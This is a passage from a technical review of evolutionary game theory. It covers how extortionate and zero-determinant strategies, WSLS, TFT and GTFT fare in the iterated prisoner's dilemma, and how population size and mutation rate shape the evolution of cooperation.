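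Play between the extortioner and WSLS repeats a short cycle in which they never cooperate in the same round. After mutual defection, WSLS cooperates and the extortioner defects. Because their moves differed, WSLS defects in the next round, while the extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7. If the extortioner cooperates, a third round of mutual defection follows; otherwise, the second round is already mutual defection. A cycle therefore lasts 2 + 5/7 rounds on average, in which WSLS loses 1 once and gains 3 with probability 5/7. It earns (15/7 − 1)/(19/7) = 8/19, or 0.42 per round, and the extortioner earns twice that.

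ALLC players do best to tolerate extortion when it is common, and extortioners do best when there are many cooperators to exploit. Hilbe and colleagues show that the two therefore coexist in a large population, with extortioners and cooperators in the ratio c(χ − 1) to b + c. In the standard case, 20 per cent of the population are extortioners. TFT, WSLS and ALLD can each invade this mixture.

### From ALLD to WSLS

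Hilbe and colleagues study these five strategies in a population that evolves by pairwise imitation, with b = 3, c = 1, χ = 2 and a selection strength of 1. They calculate each strategy's long-run share when mutations are rare and simulate the process at a mutation rate of 0.05.

If only ALLD and WSLS are available, the population mostly defects at both mutation rates and at every population size studied. In the rare-mutation limit, ALLD's share stays at 88 per cent whatever the population size, because WSLS's payoff advantages over ALLD always add up to −2. Adding either extortioners or TFT makes WSLS the most common strategy in large populations. Adding ALLC as well makes little difference. Extortioners are not the most common strategy in any of these combinations.

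The next table shows the size of the effect in the standard case. It gives the average number of mutants that appear before WSLS takes over a population of 100 defectors, and ALLD's long-run share of the time. All mutations are equally likely. Mistakes are vanishingly rare, except in the row with STFT, where players make none.

| Strategies available | Mutants before WSLS takes over | Time at ALLD |
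|---|---|---|
| ALLD, WSLS | 16 million | 88% |
| ALLD, WSLS, extortioner | 210 | 0.005% |
| ALLD, WSLS, extortioner, ALLC | 515 | 0.008% |
| ALLD, WSLS, TFT | 54 | 0.0006% |
| ALLD, WSLS, STFT | 210 | 0.005% |

An extortioner takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.01, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁸ for WSLS, and a WSLS player then takes over from the extortioners with probability 0.35. Half of all mutants among defectors are extortioners, so the first step takes 200 mutants on average and the second only about six. Occasionally ALLD drifts back in before WSLS arrives, which brings the total to 210 mutants. WSLS then lasts so long that extortioners make up the whole population only about one millionth of the time, so someone looking only at long-run shares would hardly notice that they mattered.

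ALLC delays WSLS because a third of the mutations produce it, and because it often replaces the extortioners before WSLS does, which gives ALLD a chance to return. This more than doubles the number of mutants needed before WSLS takes over, but the population still spends almost no time defecting.

WSLS can gain before extortioners have replaced every defector. Suppose that extortioners make up a share e of a large population and ALLD makes up the rest. A rare WSLS player earns 0.42e − 0.5(1 − e), while everyone else earns practically nothing, so WSLS is ahead when e is above 54 per cent. As in the two-step invasions through STFT and ALLC, this early advantage may not last. ALLD earns 1.5 against WSLS and extortioners earn only 0.84, so the spread of WSLS helps defectors more than extortioners. Under the replicator equation, a few WSLS players take over only if the extortioners' initial share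 is above 11/15, or 73 per cent. If it is between the two thresholds, WSLS first spreads and then dies out, leaving defectors with a larger share than before.

In a population of 100, about one in 73 extortioner mutants reaches the higher threshold by drift. If WSLS mutants arise often enough to be present at that point, they can spread before the other 27 defectors disappear. In a simulation by Hilbe and colleagues with 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.05, the population escapes defection in this way, and its average payoff then stays close to 2. In a matching run without extortioners, the population remains at ALLD.

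TFT works slightly better than extortioners in their calculations. They attribute TFT's entry to selection and extortioners' entry to drift, whereas Hilbe and colleagues attributed both to neutral drift in their 2012 preprint. Both descriptions of TFT's entry are partly right, since TFT depends on chance only for its first few copies.

The result also holds for payoffs other than those of the donation game. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, ALLD is more common than WSLS in a population of just these two strategies once T exceeds 4. Adding extortioners or TFT keeps WSLS more common than ALLD at larger values of T. This effect disappears as T approaches 5, where a defector earns as much against WSLS as WSLS players earn from one another.

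### Why extortioners do not last

An extortioner always earns more than its partner, but the partner may still earn more than the average extortioner. Suppose that one WSLS player joins M − 1 extortioners and earns w against each of them. Each extortioner earns χw in its one game with the WSLS player and nothing in its M − 2 games with other extortioners, which averages χw/(M − 1). The WSLS player is ahead if

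w > χw / (M − 1), that is, if M > 1 + χ.

The payoff w cancels out, so the condition is the same for any mutant that earns a positive payoff from extortioners. For χ = 2, a population of four meets the condition. An extortioner with χ = 100 would be safe from a lone WSLS player in any population of fewer than 101 players.

Hilbe and colleagues illustrate the effect of population size with this greedier extortioner. WSLS earns 0.01 against extortioners and 2 against itself, while extortioners earn 1.13 against WSLS. If 40 per cent of a very large population plays WSLS, its players average 0.81 and the extortioners 0.45. With the same share in a population of five, WSLS players average 0.51 and extortioners 0.57, because each WSLS player has only one other to cooperate with, while each extortioner has two to exploit.

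In the standard case with χ = 2, ALLD, WSLS and extortioners share the time as follows:

| Players | ALLD | WSLS | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | 30% | 66% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 0.0001% |

Five hand-picked strategies might have given extortioners an unusually good or bad set of opponents, so Hilbe and colleagues also let mutants adopt any strategy that depends only on the previous round. They drew each mutant's four probabilities of cooperating at random and introduced 10 million mutants one after another, at a selection strength of 100. They then measured the share of time the population's strategy was close to an extortioner's and compared it with the share expected without selection.

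Extortioners, equalizers and zero-determinant strategies as a whole exceeded this neutral share only in populations of about ten players or fewer. In populations above 20, strategies close to WSLS prevailed more than 98 per cent of the time, although they make up only about 2 per cent of possible strategies. Average payoffs rose with population size because strategies close to WSLS prevailed in larger populations.

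Extortioners do well in small populations because players do not meet themselves, which matters most in small groups. When Hilbe and colleagues let players interact with themselves as well, WSLS-like strategies prevailed in small populations too. Extortion also declined in larger populations with benefits of 3, 4 and 5, with selection strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and in a model that replaces the whole population in each generation. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, extortioners did well in slightly larger populations, of up to about 20.

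Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, reach the same conclusion from different models. Their main example is a nearly ideal equalizer, which holds every opponent to a payoff of 2 in a game where mutual cooperation yields 3. It gets 2.45 against WSLS and so wins every match. But two equalizers playing each other also get only 2 each, while two WSLS players get 3 each. WSLS therefore displaces the equalizer from any starting mixture under the replicator equation, and also does so in simulations of 1,024 players. When the strategies could mutate, a population that started with this equalizer evolved into more generous cooperators.

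This equalizer could not lead a population out of ALLD, however, because it sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. It therefore averages 0.75 against defectors, who earn 1 from one another. Extortioners never cooperate after mutual defection, so they can drift in.

Adami and Hintze suggest that coercive strategies could last by using a visible tag to recognise and cooperate with their own kind. Their equalizer then outcompetes ALLD whenever it starts above 20 per cent of the population. They expect this advantage to be short-lived because other players can evolve to counteract it, for example by copying the tag.

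Strategies other than WSLS can also succeed extortioners. GTFT with q = 1/3 earns 0.73 against extortioners in the standard case, more than WSLS does. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identifies a class of generous strategies that replace extortioners and dominate in large populations. These strategies cooperate with others and forgive defection.

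### When the victims belong to another population

Extortioners hold one another back only if they play against one another. Hilbe and colleagues therefore consider two separate populations, such as hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, where every game is between a member of one and a member of the other. If hosts become extortioners, symbionts do best to cooperate, and the hosts' success does not lead hosts to meet more extortioners.

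But once the symbionts cooperate, a host can earn still more by always defecting. The symbionts then stop cooperating and the gain disappears. Extortion lasts only if the hosts evolve too slowly to switch to always defecting.

In the simulations, 40 hosts each have 20 symbionts, and everyone starts as an unconditional cooperator. When both populations evolve at the same rate, both end up near ALLD. When the symbionts evolve 200 times faster, they first gain by defecting. The hosts then gradually become extortioners, and the symbionts return to cooperation because it is now their best reply. The hosts end up earning more than 2, the payoff for full mutual cooperation, while the symbionts earn close to zero. This is an example of the *Red King effect*, in which the population that evolves more slowly gains more.

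Extortion is a lasting outcome here, not a step towards something else. The cooperation it produces is also very unequal, with hosts gaining on average more than ten times as much as symbionts.

### On networks, the updating rule decides

In all the models so far, every player is equally likely to meet every other. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, place ALLC, ALLD and extortioners on networks, where players meet only their neighbours. They compare imitation of a neighbour with *myopic best response*, in which a player considers a randomly chosen alternative strategy and usually switches if that strategy would earn more against the current neighbours.

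Under imitation, extortioners have no lasting effect. If the benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for cooperators to survive alongside defectors, extortioners die out. Otherwise cooperators die out, and the population drifts between ALLD and extortioners. ALLD usually wins because it exploited cooperators better and so is more common when they disappear.

Under myopic best response, extortioners sustain cooperation. With only ALLC and ALLD, cooperators disappear once the benefit is less than about 12 times the cost. With extortioners of factor 1.5 present, cooperators survive even when the benefit is only twice the cost. In a population of pure defectors, extortioners appear first, because a player who switches from ALLD to extortion loses nothing. By chance they form small clusters, and a player inside one does better by cooperating. Defectors later exploit the cooperators, and the cycle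 repeats. Szolnoki and Perc compare the extortioners to a Trojan horse that lets cooperators in among the defectors.

The two rules differ in how players compare payoffs and also in whether a lost strategy can return. Myopic players can adopt a strategy that nobody around them uses, so extortioners can always return. The imitation runs have no mutation, so a strategy that dies out cannot come back. These runs show that imitation does not preserve extortioners on a network, but do not test whether occasional extortioner mutants could help a defecting network escape.

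*Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* adds TFT and WSLS to the same model. Under imitation on a square lattice, extortioners again die out. WSLS takes over when the benefit is high relative to the cost, and WSLS, TFT and ALLD replace one another in a cycle when the benefit is relatively low. Under myopic best response, all five strategies can coexist. Defectors first spread among WSLS players, extortioners and TFT players then drift in among the defectors, and ALLC finally spreads among the extortioners. The extortion factor hardly affects each strategy's share of the population.

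The payoff table in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* gives WSLS and extortioners equal payoffs against each other. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of extortion, which implies that an extortioner should earn χ times as much as WSLS. With χ = 1.5, WSLS receives 1.5 times what it should from each extortioner, which makes the exact shares less reliable. The error does not affect the three-strategy model, which does not include WSLS.

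### Is extortion a catalyst?

Extortioners raise the rate at which WSLS replaces ALLD by a factor of tens of thousands. They do not speed up the return to ALLD, because an extortioner takes over a WSLS population with a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. The balance therefore shifts from 88 per cent defection to almost none. Hilbe and colleagues describe extortioners as catalysts of cooperation, but a chemical catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions and leaves the final balance unchanged.

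The word also suggests that extortion has some special power to bring about cooperation. The comparison with STFT is evidence against this, because STFT demands no unequal share and leads to WSLS just as quickly. Without mistakes, ALLD, extortioners that open with defection, and STFT all belong to one family. Each opens with defection, never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates with some probability p after cooperation. ALLD has p = 0, STFT has p = 1, and extortioners lie between c/b and 1. All members of the family are neutral to one another, so a population can drift among them. WSLS earns

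(bp − c) / (2 + p)

against such a strategy. This is −0.5 at p = 0, zero at p = 1/3, 0.42 for the extortioner with χ = 2, and 0.67 for STFT. The more an extortioner demands, the less it helps WSLS.

Greed has little effect on the total waiting time, though, because the slow part is the neutral step out of ALLD. Raising χ from 2 to 100 lowers WSLS's chance of replacing the extortioners from 0.35 to 0.07, but increases the average number of mutants before WSLS replaces ALLD only from 210 to about 260.

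Another way to identify a catalyst is to remove it and see what changes. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Identifying Bridges and Catalysts for Persistent Cooperation Using Network-Based Approach*, do this for 25 strategies in a population of 100 with rare mutations, measuring how each strategy's presence affects the total share of strategies that cooperate fully with ALLC. An extortioner with χ = 2 ranks second, behind "win-shift, lose-stay", the reverse of WSLS. A strategy that alternates between cooperation and defection whatever the other player does ranks third. It loses payoff to defectors in every second round, so the ranking measures any influence on the long-run shares, not just the ability to drift in among defectors.

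Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) ran a more direct test in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. In their model, players can use any strategy that enforces a linear relation between the two payoffs, and each mutant differs only slightly from its parent. Excluding all mutants close to extortioners lowered the average payoff at every population size, and large populations then almost never reached cooperation.

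With such small mutations, a population at ALLD can leave only by drifting through neighbouring strategies that earn the same payoff. A more cooperative mutant can gain only after the population reaches strategies that reward cooperation, which are the extortioners. STFT is at the end of the same range, where χ is 1, so excluding everything close to extortioners also excludes STFT. The experiment therefore shows that the population needs neutral strategies that return some cooperation, but not that these strategies have to take an unequal share. When mutants could come from anywhere in the strategy set, populations were less likely to get stuck at low payoffs, because some distant mutants could invade directly.

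## What population size changes

Larger populations help cooperation in some of the models described so far and harm it in others. When extortioners are available, WSLS displaces ALLD almost completely in a population of 100 but not in a population of ten. In games with a fixed average length and no mistakes, however, the share of time the population spends at ALLD approaches 100 per cent as the population grows. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability of each route out of defection, and of each route back, falls as the population grows.

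### Where the exponent comes from

In a population of N players, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N, while TFT in an endless game takes over with a probability proportional to 1/√N. A mutant that starts at a disadvantage must reach an invasion threshold, and its chance of taking over falls exponentially as N grows. Increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 divides the neutral mutant's chance by 100 and TFT's chance in the endless game by about nine. In the ten-round game, where TFT starts at a disadvantage, the same increase divides its chance by about ten trillion.

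The exponent follows from the fixation formula. The product of the first i ratios equals exp(β × the sum of the mutant's first i payoff disadvantages). This product grows while the mutant has the lower payoff, peaks at the threshold and shrinks after it. The denominator has N terms, so it lies between the peak and N times the peak. In a large population, the peak therefore determines how fast the fixation probability falls.

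Let d be the disadvantage of a lone mutant, and g its advantage once almost everyone has copied it. As in the ten-round game, the disadvantages up to the threshold form a triangle. Its height is d and its base is N × d/(d + g), so the peak is about

exp(β × N × d² / (2(d + g))).

Tkadlec and colleagues prove this for pairwise imitation. If the mutant earns less than the resident at every mixture, the sum runs over the whole population, and d²/(2(d + g)) is replaced by the average of the mutant's disadvantages at the two ends. If d is zero, as for TFT in an infinitely repeated game, the exponent is zero and only the square root remains.

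The next table applies the formula to mutants among defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1. Games are endless unless the table gives a length.

| Mutant | Disadvantage when alone | Share at which it catches up | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFT, 1% mistakes | 0.01 | 1% | N/20,000 |
| TFT, ten rounds on average | 0.1 | 5.6% | N/360 |
| TFT, four rounds on average | 0.25 | 17% | N/48 |
| GTFT with q = 1/3 | 0.33 | 25% | N/24 |
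| WSLS | 0.5 | 50% | N/8 |
| ALLC | 1 | never | N |

The number under N is roughly the population size at which the barrier begins to matter. It is a few dozen players for GTFT and 20,000 for STFT, so the barrier hardly hinders STFT in a population of 1,000. STFT takes over a population of that size with a probability of about 0.018, compared with 0.001 for a neutral mutant, because it has an advantage over the defectors once its share passes 1 per cent.

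The barrier depends on β and N only through their product, so stronger selection raises it just as more players do. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) considers infinitely strong selection at a fixed population size. A strategy is then certain to take over if it starts above the threshold and cannot do so if it starts below.

### A theorem about large populations

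Tkadlec and colleagues apply their result to ALLD and GTFT in the rare-mutation limit. With only these two strategies, each can replace the other only by crossing a barrier, and in a large population the outcome depends on which barrier is lower. The population ends up cooperating if q is below (b − c)/(b + c) and defecting if q is above it.

With b = 1, c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, q is well below its limit of 1/3, so cooperation wins easily. A lone GTFT player's payoff is qc = 0.05 lower than the defectors', but once nearly everyone plays GTFT, its payoff is 0.4 higher than a defector's. The exponent is therefore β × N × 0.0028 for GTFT entering a population of defectors and β × N × 0.18 for a defector entering a GTFT population.

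Adding ALLC reverses the outcome. ALLD's share of the time then approaches 100 per cent as N grows, whatever the values of q and the cost. The proof uses the three-strategy weights. Every product in the weights of GTFT and ALLC includes a jump out of ALLD, and both such jumps are exponentially unlikely. ALLD's weight includes one product without any exponentially small factor, for the route from GTFT to ALLC and on to ALLD. ALLC is neutral to GTFT and takes over with probability 1/N, and ALLD then replaces ALLC with a probability that does not shrink to zero. Drift is enough to end cooperation, while defection ends only if a mutant crosses a barrier. (The preprint's statement of the theorem misprints the cooperation probabilities of both ALLD and ALLC as (0, 1). They should be (0, 0) and (1, 1).)

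At β = 10, the leading factor in the probability that a GTFT mutant replaces ALLD is exp(−2.8) in a population of 100 and exp(−28) in a population of 1,000. The full probabilities are lower, 0.0038 (one mutant in 266) and 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, because many terms near the peak add to the denominator. The population of 100 spends 72 per cent of its time at ALLD, while the population of 1,000 practically never leaves it.

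The population size at which the limit takes effect depends on q, because the exponent is proportional to q². Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the size at which the exponent reaches 1 from 36 players to about 4,000. Below that size, GTFT with q = 0.01 invades a population of defectors about as easily as TFT does.

### The same limit with other strategies

The theorem depends on GTFT's initial disadvantage. Replacing GTFT with TFT in an endless game without mistakes removes this disadvantage. The number of mutants that appear before TFT is replaced is then proportional to N, but for ALLD it is proportional to √N, so ALLD's share falls towards zero as N grows.

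The table compares four sets of strategies, each including ALLD and ALLC. It shows the share of time the population spends at ALLD when b = 1, c = 0.5, β = 10, games are endless, and mutations are rare and all equally likely.

| Other strategies | 10 players | 100 | 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT with q = 0.1 | 37% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| TFT, no mistakes | 19% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| TFT, vanishingly rare mistakes | 62% | 81% | 93% | 100% |
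| GTFT with q = 0.1 and STFT, no mistakes | 29% | 52% | 67% | 67% |

Mistakes hardly change how TFT invades, but they give ALLC a selective advantage over TFT. TFT is then replaced after only a few mutants have appeared, however large the population is. ALLD lasts until a number of mutants proportional to √N have appeared, so its share again rises towards 100 per cent as N grows.

In the last row, the population leaves both ALLD and GTFT by neutral drift. STFT replaces ALLD with probability 1/N, and GTFT or ALLC then replaces STFT almost at once, because STFT players earn nothing from one another and both newcomers earn b − c from them. GTFT and ALLC do equally well here, so each replaces STFT half the time. A population that reaches ALLC soon returns to ALLD. One that reaches GTFT stays there for about N mutants of each kind, which is as long as it stays at ALLD. The population visits ALLD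 twice for every visit to GTFT, so it spends two thirds of its time at ALLD and one third at GTFT.

Large populations therefore magnify any difference between a state that can be left by drift alone and one that can be left only by crossing a barrier. They do not inherently favour cooperation or defection. If both can be left by drift, their shares settle at levels that depend on which strategies follow the neutral mutants.

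### Why very small populations favour harming others

In a very small population, a player's effect on the others' payoffs matters as well as the player's own payoff. A lone ALLC player among defectors pays c in every game, and each defector receives b in one of its N − 1 games. The cooperator is therefore behind by

c + b/(N − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1.03 among 100 players, 2 among four and 4 when there are only two.

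With N = 2, the mutant and the resident play only each other, and the difference between their payoffs is (b + c) times the difference in how often they cooperate. A mutant earns more than the resident only if it cooperates less often. ALLD never cooperates, so no strategy can earn more than ALLD when playing against it. The 2 per round that a pair of cooperators would earn is irrelevant, because a mutant never has a second mutant to cooperate with while a resident remains.

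Biologists call behaviour *spite* when it lowers an individual's own payoff in order to lower a rival's by more. For example, a defector who replaces one of two WSLS players earns 1.5 instead of 2, and its partner's payoff falls from 2 to −0.5. At β = 1, the defector takes over with probability 0.88. Among 100 WSLS players, the same mutant would almost certainly die out, because the residents earn 2 from one another in nearly all their games. A lone defector earns more than the WSLS players only if the population has fewer than six members.

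Small populations also make the outcome more random, so a mutant's chance of taking over need not fall steadily as players are added. Pires and Broom (2022), in *More can be better*, study this for a Moran process with two strategies. The four payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways. For nine of these rankings, they prove that a single mutant's chance always falls as the population grows, and for 12 others they find examples in which it rises over some range. TFT against ALLD in a game of finite length has the ranking of the "stag hunt", a game in which players do best when both cooperate, but a player who cooperates risks a loss if the partner does not. This is the only ranking with an invasion threshold for which they find such a rise, and the chance sometimes reaches a single peak before falling towards zero.

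Pairwise imitation can produce the same pattern. In the ten-round game with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 10, a lone TFT player takes over with these probabilities:

| Players | 2 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0.154 | 0.097 | 0.005 |

Cooperating in the first round leaves a lone TFT player 0.4 behind its rival in a population of two, but only 0.15 behind in a population of seven. In populations larger than seven, the growing number of defectors to replace matters more than the shrinking gap.

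### A critical size for extortion

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, the 2013 paper with the experiment that excluded extortioners, derives the population size at which this effect stops protecting low payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues describe each strategy by two numbers. The *baseline payoff* is what it earns against itself. The *slope* is how much its partner's payoff changes for each unit of change in its own, so an extortioner's slope is 1/χ. For b = 3 and c = 1, ALLD and STFT have a baseline of 0, while ALLC and TFT have a baseline of 2. The slope is then −1/3 for ALLD and ALLC, and 1 for STFT and TFT.

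Adaptive dynamics assumes that everyone plays the same strategy and that the population moves in small steps towards the mutants most likely to succeed. Consider a mutant with the residents' slope s whose baseline is higher by a small amount ε. When it meets a resident, it gains εs/(1 + s) and the resident gains ε/(1 + s). The mutant makes this gain in all its games, but each resident meets the mutant in only one game out of N − 1. The mutant is therefore ahead if

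s > 1/(N − 1).

Selection raises payoffs above this slope and lowers them below it. Hilbe and colleagues get the same condition by correcting payoffs for finite populations. From a player's own payoff, they subtract the sum of the two players' payoffs divided by N. One part of the correction accounts for players not meeting themselves, and the other for the help they give to competitors.

An extortioner can be stable only if χ exceeds N − 1, which matches the 1 + χ condition for a lone WSLS mutant. The critical slope is 1 with two players, 1/3 with four, and 0.01 with 100. No strategy can have a slope above 1, so with two players payoffs fall to the level of mutual defection from almost any starting point.

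Two strategies with the same baseline earn that baseline against each other whatever their slopes, so selection does not act on the slope, which changes only by drift. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that drift lets populations leave both defection and cooperation. A defecting population drifts from ALLD towards extortion until its slope passes the critical value, after which selection favours more cooperative mutants. A cooperating population drifts from TFT towards ALLC until its slope falls below the critical value, and defection then spreads. The critical slope is lower in a larger population, so the slope has to drift less for the population to leave defection and more for it to leave cooperation.

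In the simulations, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 10, populations of two earned close to nothing most of the time. Populations of 10 and 100 had payoffs near either 0 or 2 most of the time. The average payoff in populations of 100 was more than six times that in populations of two. Payoffs rose with population size whether mutations were rare or frequent, and whether or not mutants resembled their parents.

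This seems to conflict with both the theorem about GTFT and the earlier finding that intermediate population sizes are best for a single TFT mutant. Hilbe and colleagues resolve the second conflict by noting that cooperative strategies do not have to invade defectors directly when extortioners can drift in first. The same explanation applies to the theorem, because none of its three strategies is a neutral mutant of ALLD. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) shows that many generous strategies are robust, meaning that no mutant is more likely to replace them than a neutral mutant would be. In a large population, a mutant is therefore no more likely to replace such a strategy directly than a neutral mutant is to replace ALLD.

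These results are for two-player games. In *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021), extortioners prevail only in very small populations if the groups that play together are small, but they can prevail in populations of any size if the groups are large.

### A likely takeover can still be slow

Antal and Scheuring calculate the average number of steps that successful mutants need to take over the population in a Moran process, which can't be read from the fixation probability alone. Dividing this number by the population size N gives the time in generations. In one generation, each player is replaced once on average.

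| Mutant | Chance of taking over | Generations if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1/N | about N |
| TFT among defectors, endless game | proportional to 1/√N | proportional to √N |
| Mutant with a barrier to cross | exponentially small | proportional to ln N |

In a large population, the takeover that is least likely to succeed is also the fastest when it does. A mutant strategy that stays below its invasion threshold for long will almost certainly die out, so the few that succeed are those that passed the threshold quickly. Antal and Scheuring tried about 50,000 random games at each population size from 2 to 100 and found no game with an invasion threshold in which a successful takeover was slower than a neutral one.

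When mutations are rare, most of the time is spent waiting for a mutant that will succeed. A larger population produces more mutants, but each has a lower chance of taking over. If every player mutates to a given strategy at rate m per generation, N players produce Nm such mutants, and a fraction 1/N of them take over if they are neutral, so neutral takeovers begin at rate m whatever the population size. As N grows, takeovers by TFT in an endless game become more frequent, in proportion to √N, while those that must cross a barrier still become exponentially rare. The extra mutants do not change the long-run shares, because they speed up the exits from defection and cooperation equally.

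But this calculation requires mutations to become rarer as the population grows. Under pairwise imitation, players copy an equally successful player only half the time, so a neutral mutant that takes over a population of 1,000 needs about 2,000 generations to do it. At a mutation rate of one in 10,000, about 200 more mutants appear in that time, so the population rarely stays uniform for long.

Large populations can behave quite differently from the rare-mutation limit. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* simulates three genotypes, each one mutation away from the others, with payoffs measured in simulated robots. Small populations cycled between cooperation and defection, while large ones settled into a stable, mostly cooperative mixture.

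## What the mutation rate changes

Most of the long-run shares given so far come from the rare-mutation limit, in which each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears. Simulations need a positive mutation rate, and people who copy one another probably also experiment fairly often. With the same strategies, payoffs and number of players, a population that almost always defects in the limit can cooperate most of the time at higher mutation rates.

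### When mutations are rare enough

Under pairwise imitation, a neutral takeover in a population of N players takes about 2N² single updates, or 20,000 when N is 100. For takeovers to finish before another mutation interferes, the mutation rate μ has to be well below 1/N², which is 1 in 10,000 for 100 players. Earlier researchers supported this rule with simulations and comparisons of time scales.

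Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) prove a weaker condition in *How small are small mutation rates?* For two strategies, they compare the population's true long-run distribution over all compositions with the distribution in the rare-mutation limit. The table shows which mutation rates keep these distributions close in a large population.

| How the two strategies compare | Example | Mutation rate |
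|---|---|---|
| One does better at every mixture | ALLD and ALLC | Well below 1/(N ln N) is enough |
| Each is the best reply to itself | ALLD and TFT, ten rounds on average | Well below 1/(N ln N) is enough |
| Neutral | TFT and ALLC | Well below 1/(N ln N) is enough |
| Each does better when it is rare | CTFT and STFT | Has to be below about exp(−N)/√N |

This condition is weaker than the N² rule because 99 out of 100 neutral mutants die out, most of them within a few generations. Averaged over all neutral mutants, including those that take over, the population stays mixed after a mutation for

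2N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

updates. The sum in brackets grows like ln N. Among 100 players the result is 1,035 updates, or about ten generations. The next table gives the exact share of time that 100 players spend in a uniform state when there are two neutral strategies and every mutation switches a player to the other one.

| Mutation rate | Time with only one strategy present |
|---|---|
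| 0.00001 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 38% |
| 0.0022 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% |

The fourth rate, 0.0022, is 1/(N ln N) for 100 players. The population is mixed most of the time at this rate, so the formula gives only an order of magnitude, not a safe upper limit. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) uses the formula as a threshold for populations of 60, where it gives 0.004. Its low rate, 0.0001, is far enough below this to be safe. The same study finds that the rare-mutation calculation can still predict the most frequent strategy at higher rates, but the simulations below show that this does not hold for repeated games in general.

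The last kind of game in the first table requires a much lower mutation rate for the population to be uniform most of the time, because selection keeps both strategies present. The exponent in exp(−N) omits a constant factor that depends on the payoffs and the selection strength. For CTFT and STFT in games of four rounds on average, with β = 1, the full expression is exp(−N/48). This is about one in eight for 100 players but about one in a billion for 1,000, so the larger population is hardly ever uniform at any realistic mutation rate.

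Wu and colleagues speculate that their result also holds for more than two strategies if no mixture is stable, but do not prove it. Their result compares populations whose mutation rates stay constant, whereas *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations* (2026) considers a single population whose mutation rate declines over time. The share of time this population spends in each state settles at a long-run value if the rate declines slowly enough, but may never settle if it declines too fast. How slow the decline must be depends on the barriers between states.

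### A second mutant before the first has taken over

With three strategies, the N² rule matters again. A neutral mutant can remain common for hundreds of generations without taking over, and in that time a second mutant can appear, benefit from the first one's presence and take over. Population geneticists call this *stochastic tunnelling*, because the population moves from one uniform state to another without passing through the uniform state in between.

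In the genetic version, the first mutation is neutral and a second one in the same individual is advantageous. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) analyses the case where mutations are so rare that they take over the population one after another. The first mutation then takes over at rate μ₁, the rate at which it occurs per individual, whatever the population size.

Tunnelling can be faster. A neutral lineage reaches k copies with probability 1/k and takes roughly k generations to get there, so it gives the second mutation about k² chances to arise. Let μ₂ be the rate of the second mutation and ρ the probability that the descendants of its first carrier survive. Success becomes likely when k² × μ₂ρ is about 1, which means k = 1/√(μ₂ρ), and the lineage gets that far with probability √(μ₂ρ). In the Moran process, the rate of tunnelling per generation is therefore

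N × μ₁ × √(μ₂ρ).

This formula holds only if √(μ₂ρ) is well above 1/N, since otherwise the first mutant takes over before the second appears. Nμ₁ must also be well below 1, so that different first mutants rarely overlap. Any disadvantage of the first mutant must be well below √(μ₂ρ). If both mutations have the same rate μ and ρ is close to 1, μ must lie between 1/N² and 1/N. Schweinsberg (2008), in *The waiting time for m mutations*, studies the general case of m mutations and likewise finds several kinds of behaviour, depending on how the mutation rate changes with population size.

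With 1,000 individuals, μ₂ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.5, about one first mutant in 140 leads to a takeover by tunnelling, while only one in 1,000 would take over by itself. The one-in-140 rate does not change as the population grows.

Repeated games differ because the second mutant's advantage depends on how common the first one is. In the four-round escape from ALLD through STFT, CTFT has an advantage only once STFT makes up 26 per cent of the population. Whatever the population size, a neutral mutant is about four times as likely to reach 26 per cent as to take over, so tunnelling can make this escape at most about four times faster.

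Even so, it happens at mutation rates that seem very low. An STFT mutant that reaches 26 per cent of 1,000 players spends an average of about 700 generations above that share before it dies out or takes over. If one update in 100,000 produces a CTFT player, about seven appear in that time.

### Cooperation falls, rises and falls again

At still higher rates, several mutants are present at once nearly all the time, and calculations that follow one mutant at a time no longer work. Tkadlec and colleagues simulated this case. Their populations have 100 or 200 players in most runs, with endless games, b = 1 and β = 10. Players can use any *reactive* strategy, which cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and with probability q after the other player defects. Each mutant has a random p and q between 0 and 1. Each run starts from a random population and lasts at least a billion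 updates.

When the mutation rate is 1, every update is a mutation, and players cooperate in exactly half of all rounds, whatever the cost of cooperation. This follows by symmetry, because swapping cooperation and defection turns the set of reactive strategies into itself. As the mutation rate falls from 1, cooperation first drops towards zero, then jumps to nearly 100 per cent at a rate of around 0.1, and drops towards zero again at around 0.0001. Tkadlec and colleagues call the first dip the "valley" and the range of high cooperation the "hump". Their exact positions depend on the cost and the population size.

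With 100 players, mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03 are best for cooperation. The mutation rate has the largest effect when the benefit is less than twice the cost. In that case, there is little cooperation in the rare-mutation limit, but there can be a lot at a rate of 0.01, especially in populations of at least 50.

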